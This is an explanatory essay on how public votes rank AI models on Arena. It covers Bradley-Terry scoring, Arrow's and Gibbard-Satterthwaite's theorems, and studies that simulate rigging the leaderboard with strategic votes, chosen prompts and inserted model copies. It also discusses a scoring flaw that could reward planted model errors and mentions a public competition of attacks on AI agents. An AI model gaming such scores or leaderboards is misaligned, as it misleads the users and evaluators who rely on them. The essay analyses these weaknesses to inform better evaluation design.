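# Mechanism design for public input into AI evaluation and improvement

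## What public input is and how it can be gamed

Public input is any judgement, question or report that members of the public contribute to testing or training an AI model. People compare chatbot answers, press approval buttons, write test questions, report failures and answer surveys about how models should behave. Developers, who build models and submit them for evaluation, train on this material and advertise the good results.

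Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules so that people pursuing their own interests still produce the result the rule-maker wants. Social choice theory, a related field, studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. A public signal is any score, ranking or body of feedback from the public that developers can see and act on. Both fields apply here because nearly everyone involved in a public signal has some reason to distort it. A developer gains customers from a high rank. A voter may want a favourite company to win, or may just want to finish voting quickly.

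### The forms of public input

The most visible form of public input is the paired vote, in which a person types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. This takes little effort from the rater (anyone who votes on, scores or compares model answers), who only states a preference and doesn't have to learn a scale. Clicking the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a chatbot's answer takes even less effort. But the person clicking sees only one answer and knows which company's chatbot gave it, and the click goes straight to that company.

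Members of the public also write test questions. On a voting site, the rater supplies the prompt for every vote. This has an advantage over a fixed test, because developers can't train a model on questions that nobody has asked yet. But whoever writes a question can choose one that favours a particular model.

Failure reports come from people who set out to make a model misbehave. Gal, Hendrycks and colleagues collected 1.8 million attacks on 22 AI agents in what they describe as the largest public competition of this kind. More than 60,000 of the attacks succeeded, and the researchers built a benchmark from the results.

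In surveys and deliberations, participants say what a good answer would be rather than rating one. For instance, they might say whether a model should take sides on a political question. Survey respondents answer alone, while participants in a deliberation first hear evidence and argue with each other.

A newer form of public input uses people's behavior instead of asking for their opinions. In June 2026 the voting site Arena began ranking AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools, partly by whether users download the file, retry, or show disapproval during a session. Arena presents this as a way for evaluation to expand as agents become more capable. These users are raters too, though many may not think of themselves that way.

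### One vote on Arena

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, started as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now the largest public voting site for AI models. When a user enters a request, the site shows answers from two unnamed models and reveals their names only after the user picks an answer, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*. Users may vote as often as they like. Only votes on unnamed models count toward the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. If a user chooses two models by name and compares them, Arena keeps the data for research.

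Arena pairs models only partly at random. Under its leaderboard policy of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, at least one model in every pair must be publicly available, and at least a fifth of the battles involve only public models. New or leading models may come up more often than others, and Arena reweights the votes to correct for this uneven sampling.

The landlord vote then joins the rest in a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that uses the results of paired comparisons to give each competitor one strength score. The fit also corrects for some habits of raters and quirks of the site. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company began turning 10 per cent of its ordinary one-model chats into battles in March 2026 and started counting those votes in May. It found that they favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one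 that had answered earlier in the conversation. Arena added a term to the fit to correct for each of these new biases.

A publicly available model needs at least 1,000 votes, and usually more, before Arena lists it, and the developer can't stop the process once it has begun. Arena tests an unreleased model under a codename and sends the result privately to the developer, who may withdraw the model partway through. If the developer later releases the model, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Arena's *How It Works* tells users that it also gives the developer conversation data from these tests, with personal details removed, to help improve the model. So the landlord letter may affect a published score, and it may also reach a developer who uses it to improve the next version.

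Arena (2026) reports that its text ranking was based on 9,191,536 votes over 422 models on 18 November 2026. For the whole site, the company claims more than 10 million monthly users, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. If these figures are right, users cast about one vote for every eight or nine conversations, partly because some modes of the site don't offer voting, and the scores reflect the users who choose to vote.

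Even when the vote totals are large, a single model's rating can rest on few votes. In the Arena standings for 23–29 November, published in the Chinese technology site IT之家's weekly *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 1,527 points, give or take 10, on 4,255 votes. Those votes were less than 0.05 per cent of all votes in the text ranking. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came second with 1,520 points, give or take 5, on 28,856 votes. The two ranges overlap. If Arena's points work like the chess ratings they resemble, a model with a seven-point lead would win about 51 of every 100 direct comparisons.

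Arena, then called LMArena, told its users that their preferences had already changed how labs train models and which ones they release. The company has an interest in saying so, but at least one case is on record. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that Arena described as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" in a statement reproduced by Simon Willison (Willison (2025)). Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer. It released more than 2,000 battle results for inspection and said it would add the downloadable version of the model to the ranking. Under the present policy, a developer who wants an early listing must confirm in writing that the model being tested is identical to the one it will release.

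### The players and what they know

Only raters know what they wanted from an answer and whether they read both answers before voting. Most presumably come for the free help and vote in passing, but some have a favourite model, and some may work for a developer.

Developers know what they trained on, how many versions they tried and why they entered the one they did. They want a high rank. Google presented Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025 as first on every LMArena ranking, according to a ZDNet Korea article that the outlet says AI tools helped to write. Developers also want accurate feedback, since a company that misjudges its models will build worse ones. Private results let a developer give its engineers an accurate figure while showing the public a flattering one.

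Developers also don't all have the same information. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a review of 2 million Arena battles, found that a handful of companies had received far more data and private testing than the rest. Cohere, which has its own models on Arena, estimated that makers of proprietary models received 62.8 per cent of Arena's data. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that larger labs submit more models because they develop more, and that every developer has access. *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* (Dominguez-Olmedo, 2025) proposed releasing all the data to remove the inequality.

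The evaluator is whoever sets the rules of a test or ranking and publishes the result. Arena, for example, can see every vote and every private score, but not whether a rater is sincere or what data a developer trained on. It wants a ranking that people trust, and it also needs raters and developers to keep participating. These aims sometimes conflict. Arena's *$100M in eight months* likens voting on the site to democratic participation. The company makes its money by selling evaluations, some of them to the labs it ranks.

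Outside testers are people or organizations other than the developer that test models, such as auditors, red-teamers (people who attack a model to expose its faults), and ranking companies. Arena is therefore both an outside tester and an evaluator. Outside testers know their own methods and how hard they looked, but otherwise they know only what developers and evaluators choose to show them. They want access to models, payment, and a reputation for finding problems, and they can lose that access after an unwelcome finding.

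### Mechanisms and honest behaviour

A mechanism is a rule that turns participants' reports and actions into an outcome, such as a ranking, a payment or a trained model. Arena's mechanism includes its scoring formula as well as the rules for who may vote, which pairs appear, when a developer may withdraw a model and what data the developer gets back.

A mechanism is incentive compatible if honest behaviour is each participant's best choice, given some assumption about what the others do. It is strategyproof if honest reporting is best whatever the others do, which is a much stronger property. Honesty for a rater means voting for the answer they prefer, while for a developer it means something like entering the model it intends to release and not manipulating the votes.

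In a small example election, seven raters choose the best of three models, A, B and C. Each has one vote, the most votes wins, and a coin toss settles ties. Six have voted, three for A and three for B. The seventh likes C best, then B, then A. An honest vote for C would leave A and B tied, giving A, the rater's last choice, an even chance of winning. A vote for B would make B win outright. The seventh rater does better by misreporting, so the rule isn't strategyproof.

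If raters don't know how others will vote and have no reason to think one model is more popular than another, a single vote is equally likely to decide between any two of A, B and C. Each rater's best strategy is then to vote for their real favourite, so the same rule is incentive compatible. If C is removed, this assumption is no longer needed. Majority choice between two options is strategyproof because voting for the model you like less can only help it win.

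The outcome of the three-model election depended on what the raters knew. Arena publishes its standings, so a partisan rater knows which model needs help. But it hides the models' names in each battle, so the rater shouldn't be able to tell which answer to vote for. Much of the protection comes from hiding the names rather than from how the votes are counted, and it lasts only as long as raters can't recognise a model by its writing style.

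### Overfitting, gaming and disagreement

Overfitting is improvement on a particular test or signal that does not carry over to what it was meant to measure. It can happen unintentionally. A developer might train on Arena conversations in good faith and end up with a model that is very good at what Arena's users ask but no better at its customers' work. Gaming is acting to raise a score or rank without improving what the score was meant to measure. Employees who vote for their own company's model are gaming but not overfitting, because the model hasn't changed. A developer that trains for the test, knowing the gain won't carry over, is both overfitting and gaming.

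Meta's Llama 4 entry is harder to classify as gaming. If Arena exists to measure which answers people like, tuning a model to be liked is a legitimate way to score well. But anyone who used the ranking to decide which model to download would have got a different model from the one that was scored. Arena objected to Meta's lack of disclosure, not to the tuning. Whether an entry counts as gaming depends on what the score is for, so an evaluator that leaves its purpose vague will have trouble showing that an entry gamed it.

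Two careful raters can also honestly prefer different answers because one wants brevity and the other wants detail. Neither is mistaken, and collecting more votes won't remove the disagreement. This complicates any defence against gaming, because votes that differ from the rest may come from manipulators or from a sincere minority. An evaluator that discards unusual votes will stop some cheating but also exclude some people with unusual needs.

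Whole rankings can also disagree. In March 2026, a vote-based ranking from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, placed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro third and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 sixth. Arena's November list, which is much longer, has them in the opposite order, with Sonnet 76th and Gemini 91st. Gaming could cause such a reversal, but so could differences in the users, the prompts or the statistical correction for style, and the ranks alone aren't enough to identify the cause.

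### Goodhart's law and what it leaves open

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, when writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its usual wording, that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. On Arena, this would mean that votes become a worse measure of quality as developers compete harder for them.

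The law seems to describe the danger correctly, but it gives an evaluator little to act on because it treats all measures alike, and some withstand pressure much better than others. People who want to win may try to game both the two-model and the three-model election, but only the three-model election can reward a false vote. Some pressure is also useful. A developer that seeks votes by making its answers clearer has improved its product.

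Turning the warning into a better rule requires asking who could gain by behaving dishonestly, how much they could gain, what information the rule needs to prevent this, and what drawbacks prevention would have.

Arena's steerability score for agents is an example of a measure that could have been gamed. Until the end of September 2026, it measured only whether a model fixed a mistake right after a user's correction. Arena pointed out that each extra error therefore gave a model another chance to score, while a model that needed no correction got no credit. A developer could in principle have gained by leaving in small errors that its model would then fix, though there is no sign that anyone did. The size of the possible gain is unknown, because Arena gave no figure when it announced a change to the score. To fix the problem, Arena now judges every model turn it can assess, not only those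 that follow a correction. This requires more judgements, which gives the judge more chances to be wrong. New scores also aren't directly comparable with old ones until Arena publishes the recalculated older scores it has promised.

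## Turning pairwise votes into a ranking

### The Bradley-Terry model

A vote on Arena compares two models, but the ranking has to put hundreds of them in order. The Bradley-Terry model bridges the gap by assuming that the difference between two models' scores fixes each one's chance of winning. If A's score is a and B's score is b, then

P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

where e is about 2.718. Equal scores mean even chances. A lead of 1 gives the stronger model a 73 per cent chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives it 88 per cent. Arena rescales the scores to the range of Elo ratings, the system used in chess, according to Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*.

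A computer fits the scores by maximum likelihood, which means looking for the set of scores that makes the actual votes most probable. If A and B were the only models and A had won 60 of their 100 battles, the best fit would put A ahead by about 0.41, because at that lead the formula gives A a 60 per cent chance of winning. With more models, usually no set of scores reproduces every pair's results, so the best fit is a compromise. *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, by Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, explains that Arena corrects for its uneven sampling of pairs by dividing the weight of each vote by the probability that the site would show that pair. A vote on a pair that is half as likely to appear therefore counts twice as much.

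Giving each model a single score is a strong assumption. If A beats B 60 per cent of the time and B beats C 60 per cent of the time, the formula predicts that A will beat C about 69 per cent of the time, even if C is unusually good against A in particular. It also has no term for who is voting, so it treats two raters with opposite preferences the same as one rater who can't decide.

### When raters disagree

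*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when raters want different things, the fitted scores put models in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks candidates by how often, on average, voters prefer them to the others. The paper is about chatbots trained on people's comparisons, but the theorem covers any scores fitted this way.

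At the best-fitting scores, the number of wins the formula predicts for each model equals the number the model actually got. Otherwise, raising or lowering that model's score would improve the fit. A model with a higher score also has a higher predicted total, because the formula gives it a better chance against every opponent. The scores therefore rank the models in the same order as their win totals. The proof assumes unlimited votes and pairs that all come up equally often. Arena's reweighting roughly corrects for uneven pairs, but no site has unlimited votes, so a real ranking can differ from the Borda count by chance.

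Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer model A to model B and B to model C, while the other 40 per cent prefer B to C and C to A, and everyone votes honestly. Each row of the table gives one model's share of wins against each rival.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and B beats C by 100 to 0. B ranks first because its average win rate is 70 per cent, against 60 per cent for A. Fitted to these results, the Bradley-Terry formula scores B about 0.3 higher than A and predicts that B would win about 58 of every 100 battles between them, although B actually wins 40.

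Removing C from the list leaves only the battles between A and B. A wins 60 per cent of them and comes first, although no rater has changed their mind about A or B. B was ahead while C was on the list because every rater prefers B to C, while 40 per cent prefer C to A.

### Arrow's theorem

Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that the order of A and B depend only on how raters compare A with B. The Borda count violates this requirement, and so does Bradley-Terry here. The order of A and B can change even if C stays on the list. If the 40 per cent ranked C last, while still putting B first, A's total would rise to 1.6 and A would overtake B, although no rater would have changed their view of A against B.

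Fleisig and colleagues looked for this effect in a public set of more than 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. They left out one family of models at a time and checked whether the remaining models changed order. The presence of a family could move another model by one to four places. Some of that movement is chance, since removing the same number of random battles also changed the order. But the ChatGPT, Llama and Command-R families lifted some models further than random removals could. The effect seems real but modest when nobody is trying to cause it.

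The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no cleverer way of counting can get rid of the problem entirely. His theorem is about rules that take each voter's ranking of three or more candidates, whatever those rankings happen to be, and produce one group ranking. It shows that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- If every voter prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B.
- The order of A and B depends only on how voters rank those two.
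- No single voter dictates the result.

Pairwise majority voting puts A first in the example above, with or without C, but majority preferences can also form a cycle. If a third of raters rank the models A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, so no model can come first.

Arrow's theorem implies that reversals can happen for some sets of rankings, but they may be rare or small in practice. The theorem covers every possible set of rankings, and many real groups of raters are less prone to reversals. If raters shared one scale of quality and differed only by chance, as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, then adding or removing C wouldn't change the order of A and B, given enough votes. Arrow also assumed that voters supply only rankings. A rule that uses how much better one answer is than another can avoid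 the theorem's limits, provided that "much better" means the same thing to every rater. An evaluator can also publish separate rankings for different uses instead of a single ranking for everyone.

The theorem isn't about lying, either. The reversals above happen with honest votes, though voters and developers can also exploit them on purpose.

### What the score rewards

Under a Borda-style count, a model does well by being acceptable to nearly everyone. In the example, B is nobody's last choice, while 40 per cent of raters like A least. For a company choosing one chatbot for all its staff, B may well be the better pick. But someone who uses the ranking to find out whether most people prefer A or B will get the wrong answer.

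A vote also doesn't record how much the rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps school students apply to college and whose users are mostly well off. Most users would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students, but this information may determine whether poorer students can afford to go. To use made-up numbers, suppose 80 per cent of users lose 1 point of benefit from an answer that mentions the grants, and 20 per cent gain 20. Mentioning the grants benefits users by 3.2 points on average, but the answer that leaves the grants out wins 80 per cent of the votes.

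More votes wouldn't fix this, because Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method using only comparisons can always recover the order of average benefit. They also found that the usual fit does recover this order when raters' departures from the average follow the same pattern for every answer. The errors are therefore likely to be worst where a minority has an unusually large stake in one kind of answer.

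### Similar models and weighted win rate

The discussion so far has assumed that the models are fixed. In *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility*, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) asked what developers would build to be chosen as often as possible. In their setting, each developer has a fixed total amount of quality to divide among tasks such as coding and translation. For each task, users choose among all the models, and a version of the Bradley-Terry formula gives each model's chance of being picked. A user's benefit is the quality, on that task, of the model they pick.

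In one of their examples, there are two tasks and one existing model, with quality 5 on both. A newcomer has 12 points of quality to divide between the tasks. If it puts 6 on each, users choose it 73 per cent of the time. If it specialises by putting all 12 on one task, users choose it more than 99 per cent of the time there and less than 1 per cent of the time on the other, for an average of 50 per cent. The developer gets more wins from the even split, but users get more from the specialist. Their total quality is about 17 with the specialist and about 11.5 with the even split, because they can use the specialist for one task and the existing model for the other. Once a model is almost sure to win a task, extra quality there earns hardly any more wins, even though users still benefit.

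A weak newcomer with only 8 points does better by specializing, since an even split would usually lose on both tasks. Donahue and Raghavan prove that a newcomer with a large enough budget must equalize its win rate across tasks to maximize its overall win rate. In this example, the guarantee starts at 20 points, twice the existing model's total. Equalizing is never best below 10 points.

When two developers make small changes to existing models, their incentive to build similar models doesn't depend on their budgets. Each win for one is a loss for the other, so the task where a little extra quality shifts the most choices is the same for both, and both will work on it.

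Donahue and Raghavan propose scoring models by weighted win rate, which multiplies the chance that users pick a model by the quality of its answer. In the 12-point example, the even split scores about 8.8 and the specialist about 12, so the developer now prefers the specialist, which is better for users. An evaluator could collect the quality data by asking raters for a star rating as well as a vote.

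They prove that weighted win rate leaves users better off than plain win rate whenever the newcomer is strong enough for the 20-point type of guarantee to apply. The result for two developers making small changes holds unless one developer is so far behind on both tasks that its improvements hurt users, in which case weighted win rate can do worse. Improvements can hurt users because they mistakenly choose a mediocre model more often than a bad one. For example, if one model is worth 5 and another improves from 1 to 4, the average quality users receive falls from about 4.9 to 4.7.

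How much this matters in practice depends on whether developers face a fixed budget. A developer that trains a larger model may improve at everything at once. Quality also has a ceiling on many tasks. Donahue and Raghavan found much less specialization than in the two-task example when they applied their rules to published scores on 13 tasks, each capped at 10. The newcomer that maximized plain win rate scored between about 6 and 10 on every task, while the one that maximized weighted win rate scored 10 on twelve tasks and zero on the thirteenth.

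The main drawback is the need to measure quality. Donahue and Raghavan acknowledge that evaluators use win rates partly because people are bad at putting numbers on answers. A star rating would also let a partisan rater exaggerate, while a simple vote would not. Specialized chatbots are also less useful to someone who pays for only one.

### Locally stable rankings

Haghtalab and colleagues start from disagreement among raters and want a ranking with something useful near the top for every large group. In their example, 60 per cent of users rank six models in the order a, b, c, d, e, f, and 40 per cent rank them in exactly the reverse order. In every pair, the earlier letter wins by 60 to 40. They then construct a second population of ten equal groups with exactly the same pairwise results, but in which everyone's favourite is a, b or c.

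Bradley-Terry ranks the models in order from a to f for both populations. If users try only the top three, everyone in the second population finds their favourite, while 40 per cent of the first population find only the three models they like least. No rule that uses only the pooled results can distinguish the two populations, so the evaluator has to know which votes came from the same person.

They propose a condition called local stability, which limits how many users' preferences the top k models can leave out. For any model outside the top k, no more than 1/k of users may prefer it to every model inside. The top three in the first population fails because 40 per cent of users, more than a third, prefer f to all of a, b and c. Moving f to third place fixes this. A ranking is locally stable if it meets the condition at every k.

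To build one, the evaluator asks each sampled user for a series of comparisons, choosing the pairs partly based on earlier answers. It fills about half the places on a shortlist with models that represent as many users as possible. It then sets aside the users who are satisfied, fills about half the remaining places for those who aren't, and continues in this way. The evaluator repeats this for shortlists of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more models, then joins the shortlists into one ranking.

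The mathematical guarantee is weaker than the condition itself. For a single shortlist, the group left out may be about 16 times larger than 1/k of participants, and for a full ranking built this way, about 64 times larger. For a top ten, the limit for a full ranking is about 6.4 times the total number of participants, so it rules nothing out. The case for using the method there rests on simulations.

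Haghtalab and colleagues simulated a population from Arena data, with 20 models and 20 user groups based on the largest prompt categories. The Bradley-Terry ranking violated the condition at the top four and top five when users within each group were very similar, only at the top five when they were more varied, and nowhere when they were highly varied. Both versions of the new method met the condition in every case. Violations could therefore plausibly happen on Arena, but the researchers constructed the groups, and real raters may not divide by prompt type.

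The method needs many comparisons from each rater. In one run, the version with the guarantee sampled 39,080 simulated users and took a median of 24 comparisons from each. A simpler version without the guarantee took a median of 5, but sampled 74,150 users. Most conversations on Arena end without a vote. The method also assumes that a user who prefers one model to another does so on every prompt, and it can't use votes already collected, because it has to choose the pairs as it goes.

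Readers would also have to learn a new meaning for the ranks. In the example, f moves up to third although 60 per cent of users like it least. On the other hand, a developer could rise by serving a neglected group well, which is close to the kind of specialization Donahue and Raghavan want to reward.

### Equilibrium ratings

All these rules weight each topic by how often it appears in the prompts, so if half the prompts on a site are about coding, coding makes up half the score. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, simulated developers who kept adding whichever model would get the highest Elo-style rating. The models improved mainly at the skill most common in the starting prompts, at the expense of other skills. Adding new prompts because they separate models well, as some test builders do, made the imbalance worse.

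Their alternative treats evaluation as a game with three imaginary players. One player picks a prompt, and the other two each pick a model to answer it. One of these two, the king, scores when its model gives the better answer. The other, the rebel, scores when the king loses, but takes the maximum loss if it picks the same model as the king. The prompt player scores when the answers differ clearly in quality. Liu and colleagues compute an equilibrium, in which no player would gain by changing only its own choices. A model's rating is the amount the king would gain or lose by always picking that model while the other players kept to their equilibrium choices.

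Copies don't change the ratings because they give a player no new option. If someone submits the same prompt 500 times, the prompt player can spread its choices over the copies, but the total weight on that prompt stays the same. However, a game like this can have many equilibria, and standard ways of selecting one are sensitive to copies. Liu and colleagues therefore devised a selection method that treats identical options as one.

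Liu and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the equilibrium method on 17 models and 500 prompts, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge in place of human voters. At first, the method produced a ranking similar to Elo's. They then added copies of prompts on which Gemini did badly. Gemini's Elo rank had dropped sharply by the time they had added 250 copies, but its equilibrium rank was still first after 500. They warn that a judge may favour its own answers, so Gemini's first place isn't good evidence that it was the best model. The stability of its equilibrium rank is more convincing, because it is mathematically guaranteed for exact copies, whoever the judge is. The guarantee doesn't hold for prompts that are only nearly identical, although the rankings changed gradually in their tests.

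The ratings need a judgement on every pair of models for every prompt. Comparing all 422 models in Arena's text ranking this way on only 500 prompts would take about 44 million comparisons, nearly five times the number of votes behind that ranking. Visitors to a voting site also write their own prompts and see only two answers, so an AI judge would have to make nearly all of the comparisons. Liu and colleagues put the practical limit at tens of models and tens of thousands of prompts on ordinary hardware.

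Ignoring repetition also throws away information. If thousands of people need help with the same kind of spreadsheet, a ranking meant for them should presumably give spreadsheets more weight. Liu and colleagues concede that ignoring repeated votes is directly opposed to the spirit of social choice theory. Their method suits an evaluator who wants to compare models across distinct skills better than one who wants to know what the public prefers.

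### The case for keeping Bradley-Terry

Bradley-Terry is much easier to run and check than any of these alternatives. LMArena has released its ranking code, and with it a few lines of code are enough to fit the model to a public set of votes and print scores with error bars. A developer who disputes a result can repeat the calculation wherever the votes are public. To repeat an equilibrium rating, the two sides would have to agree on a judge, a measure of similarity and a way of choosing among equilibria.

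Bradley-Terry also needs relatively few votes. The 422 models in Arena's text ranking form 88,831 possible pairs. If the site had spread its 9.2 million votes evenly, each pair would have had about 103, enough to estimate that pair's win rate only to within about 10 percentage points. Bradley-Terry instead estimates one score per model, so every vote involving a model helps to estimate its score, whoever the opponent. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the site, also developed an efficient way to choose pairs, favouring those likely to reduce the uncertainty in the scores.

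LMArena publishes the best and worst rank each model could have, given the uncertainty in all the scores. In *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) point out that scores fitted to all the votes at once approach the true scores as votes accumulate, while Elo ratings updated after each battle do not. This holds only if true scores exist, meaning that one number per model explains the votes.

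The error bars can mislead if the formula doesn't fit the raters, because they account only for chance in which votes came in. With millions of votes in the three-model example, they would shrink until B's lead over A looked certain, although 60 per cent of raters prefer A.

Even so, the alternatives' own tests suggest that the harm is usually limited when nobody is manipulating the system. Equilibrium ratings gave much the same order as Elo before the copied prompts were added, and Bradley-Terry broke local stability at only one or two cut-offs in the Arena simulation. That may be enough to justify keeping Bradley-Terry as the main score. An evaluator could check it by comparing its predictions with the actual head-to-head results between leading models, which would expose the error in the three-model example.

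## Voters who try to move the ranking

### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Even honest votes can put two models in a misleading order. Raters who care which model wins can distort the order further by voting against their own preferences. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved that no ordinary voting rule removes the incentive to do this when three or more candidates can win.

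The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is about rules that take a ranking of the candidates from each voter and pick one winner. If such a rule is strategyproof and at least three candidates could win under it, it is a dictatorship, meaning that one particular voter's favourite among those candidates always wins. So if at least three candidates could win and there is no dictator, some voter will be able to get a better result by lying in some situation.

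The proof assumes that voters may hold any ranking, that chance plays no part and that no money changes hands. Dropping one of these assumptions can make honesty safe, but doing so has drawbacks. If raters cared only about the length of answers, and each preferred models closer to their own ideal length, the evaluator could pick the median rater's favourite. Nobody would gain by lying, because a false report either leaves the median where it is or moves it further from the liar's ideal. But people judge chatbots on much more than length. An evaluator could also draw one rater at random and declare that rater's favourite the winner. Nobody would have a reason to lie, but the other raters' preferences would not affect the result. Payments can also help, though they create other problems.

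The theorem still applies to Arena, even though Arena asks for votes on pairs instead of full rankings. Gibbard's version covers any procedure in which people choose actions and those actions determine the outcome. Arena draws the pairs partly by chance, but once it has drawn them, the votes alone determine which model ranks first. A majority vote between two models is strategyproof only if nothing else depends on it, and each vote on Arena also affects the rest of the ranking.

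The theorem does not show how often a false vote benefits the voter or how far it can move a model in the ranking. Researchers have tried to measure both by adding false votes to stored Arena data.

### Votes between two other models

Take again the 60 per cent of raters who rank three models A, B, C and the 40 per cent who rank them B, C, A. If everyone votes honestly, B comes first with an average win rate of 70 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for A. A's supporters can change this while still voting honestly in every battle that involves A. If just over a third of them vote for C whenever the site shows them B and C, B's win rate against C falls from 100 per cent to just under 80. B's average then falls below 60 per cent, and A comes first.

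The Bradley-Terry fit allows this because a model's score depends on the strength of its opponents, so beating a strong model raises a score more than beating a weak one. When a false vote changes C's score, it also changes how much every past win or loss against C counts. One vote has a tiny effect on a model that wasn't in the battle, but a manipulator can use every battle this way, not just the few that include the favourite.

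Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, measured how much strategic voting can raise a model's ranking, using about 1.7 million stored votes on 129 models. In the test most favourable to manipulation, the manipulator knew which models were in every battle and cast 20,000 votes. Voting strategically only when the model they wanted to promote appeared raised it by about four places on average, while doing so in every battle raised it by about ten. Even when that model never appeared, votes on other models lifted it five or six places. Adding 100,000 votes from ordinary users reduced the gain by only about one place.

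The favourites in these tests started at about 92nd place on average, so the results are weak evidence about the top of the ranking. The manipulator also had perfect knowledge. In a smaller test with 25 models, the manipulator had to guess the models' identities and sometimes guessed wrong. The gain there was about five places with access to the stored votes and about three with only the public scores.

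### How many votes it takes

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) simulated a manipulator who votes only when the model they want to promote seems to be in the comparison, and who recognises that model correctly 95 per cent of the time. Moving the second-placed model to first took 696 votes, and moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127. The lowest-ranked model needed only 381 votes to rise four places, partly because it had few votes already.

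The manipulator had to go through many battles to find each one worth voting in. Raising the fifth-placed model took about 206,000 battles, or 66 for each vote cast.

Fleisig and colleagues tested a wider range of attacks on their set of 55 models. They capped false votes and chosen prompts at 10,000 each, about a tenth of the data, and capped inserted models at 10 copies.

| What the manipulator controls | Largest gain |
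|---|---|
| Votes, with scores recalculated for each choice | 20 places |
| Votes, following a simple fixed rule | 15 places |
| Prompts | 15 places |
| Inserted models | 15 places |
| Inserted models and prompts together | 45 places |

The first kind of voting moved 23 of the 55 models up by more than ten places. The simple rule, which is mostly to vote for the weaker model, worked better near the top, where it brought fifteen models into the top five. Gains of two or three places required less than 2 per cent of all votes. The 45-place gain came from inserting models and choosing prompts, without any false votes. Only nine models rose more than ten places that way.

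Inserting a copy of a model that loses to the favourite but beats the favourite's rivals helps the favourite, because it gives the favourite more wins and the rivals more losses. Models usually gained between one and seven places, though one went from 19th to 4th. Models just below a group with similar scores were generally the easiest to move up, since a small rise in score carries them past several others.

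The results of Huang, Nasr and colleagues roughly agree with those of Fleisig and colleagues once votes are counted the same way. Fleisig and colleagues counted votes in every battle, while Huang, Nasr and colleagues counted only votes in battles where the manipulator thought the favourite was present. That is why their figure of 3,127 votes, less than 0.2 per cent of 1.7 million, looks much smaller. When every battle is counted, the move from second to first took about 2.6 per cent of the data and the move from fifth to first about 12 per cent.

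Fleisig and colleagues also found that the number of false votes needed grows in proportion to the total number of votes in the ranking. Two per cent of Arena's 9.2 million text votes would be about 184,000. One person would struggle to cast that many by hand, but a company with a strong interest in the result perhaps could.

All three studies added false votes to stored data and cast none on the live site. Their main estimates also leave out the platform's defences, and Fleisig and colleagues assume that the manipulator can identify the models. In their tests, identification was right more than 80 per cent of the time for most open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. For proprietary models it was right only 40 to 50 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The simulations therefore show what the scoring formula would allow if nothing else stopped the manipulator.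 Arena told Huang, Nasr and colleagues in January 2025 that it knew of no attempts to manipulate its ranking. This is mildly reassuring, although a careful manipulator would try to leave no trace.

### Choosing prompts that suit one model

A manipulator can raise a model's ranking by choosing prompts that favour it, without recognising any model or casting a false vote. Suppose a model wins half its battles overall but 80 per cent of those in Hungarian. A rater who writes 1,000 Hungarian prompts that reach this model, and votes honestly each time, gives it about 800 wins instead of the 500 it would get from ordinary prompts. Lying about 300 losses on ordinary prompts would have the same effect.

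Fleisig and colleagues simulated this by copying existing battles in whichever language suited the favourite best. Copying Hungarian battles moved one model from 33rd to 18th, and copying Scots battles moved another from 46th to 32nd. As few as 500 prompts shifted some ranks. Sorting prompts by features such as creativity or mathematics instead of language gave gains of up to 14 places, so filtering out a sudden burst of one language wouldn't solve the problem.

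Any one of these votes is hard to call gaming, because a Hungarian speaker who uses the site every day produces exactly the same data as someone trying to help a model that is good at Hungarian. The prompts these voters choose can also distort later tests that reuse them to compare new models.

### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the fewest votes they could remove from a ranking to change its leader. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two made two preview versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 swap first and second place.

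Checking every possible group of votes would take too long, so the researchers estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models. They remove the votes that contribute most and then refit the ranking exactly. Any reversal they report is therefore real, though they may miss others. The two votes here were surprising losses by one of the previews to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Surprising results have more influence because the fit adjusts scores by the difference between the actual and predicted results. A model's score falls almost twice as much when it loses a battle it had a 95 per cent chance of winning as when it loses an even one.

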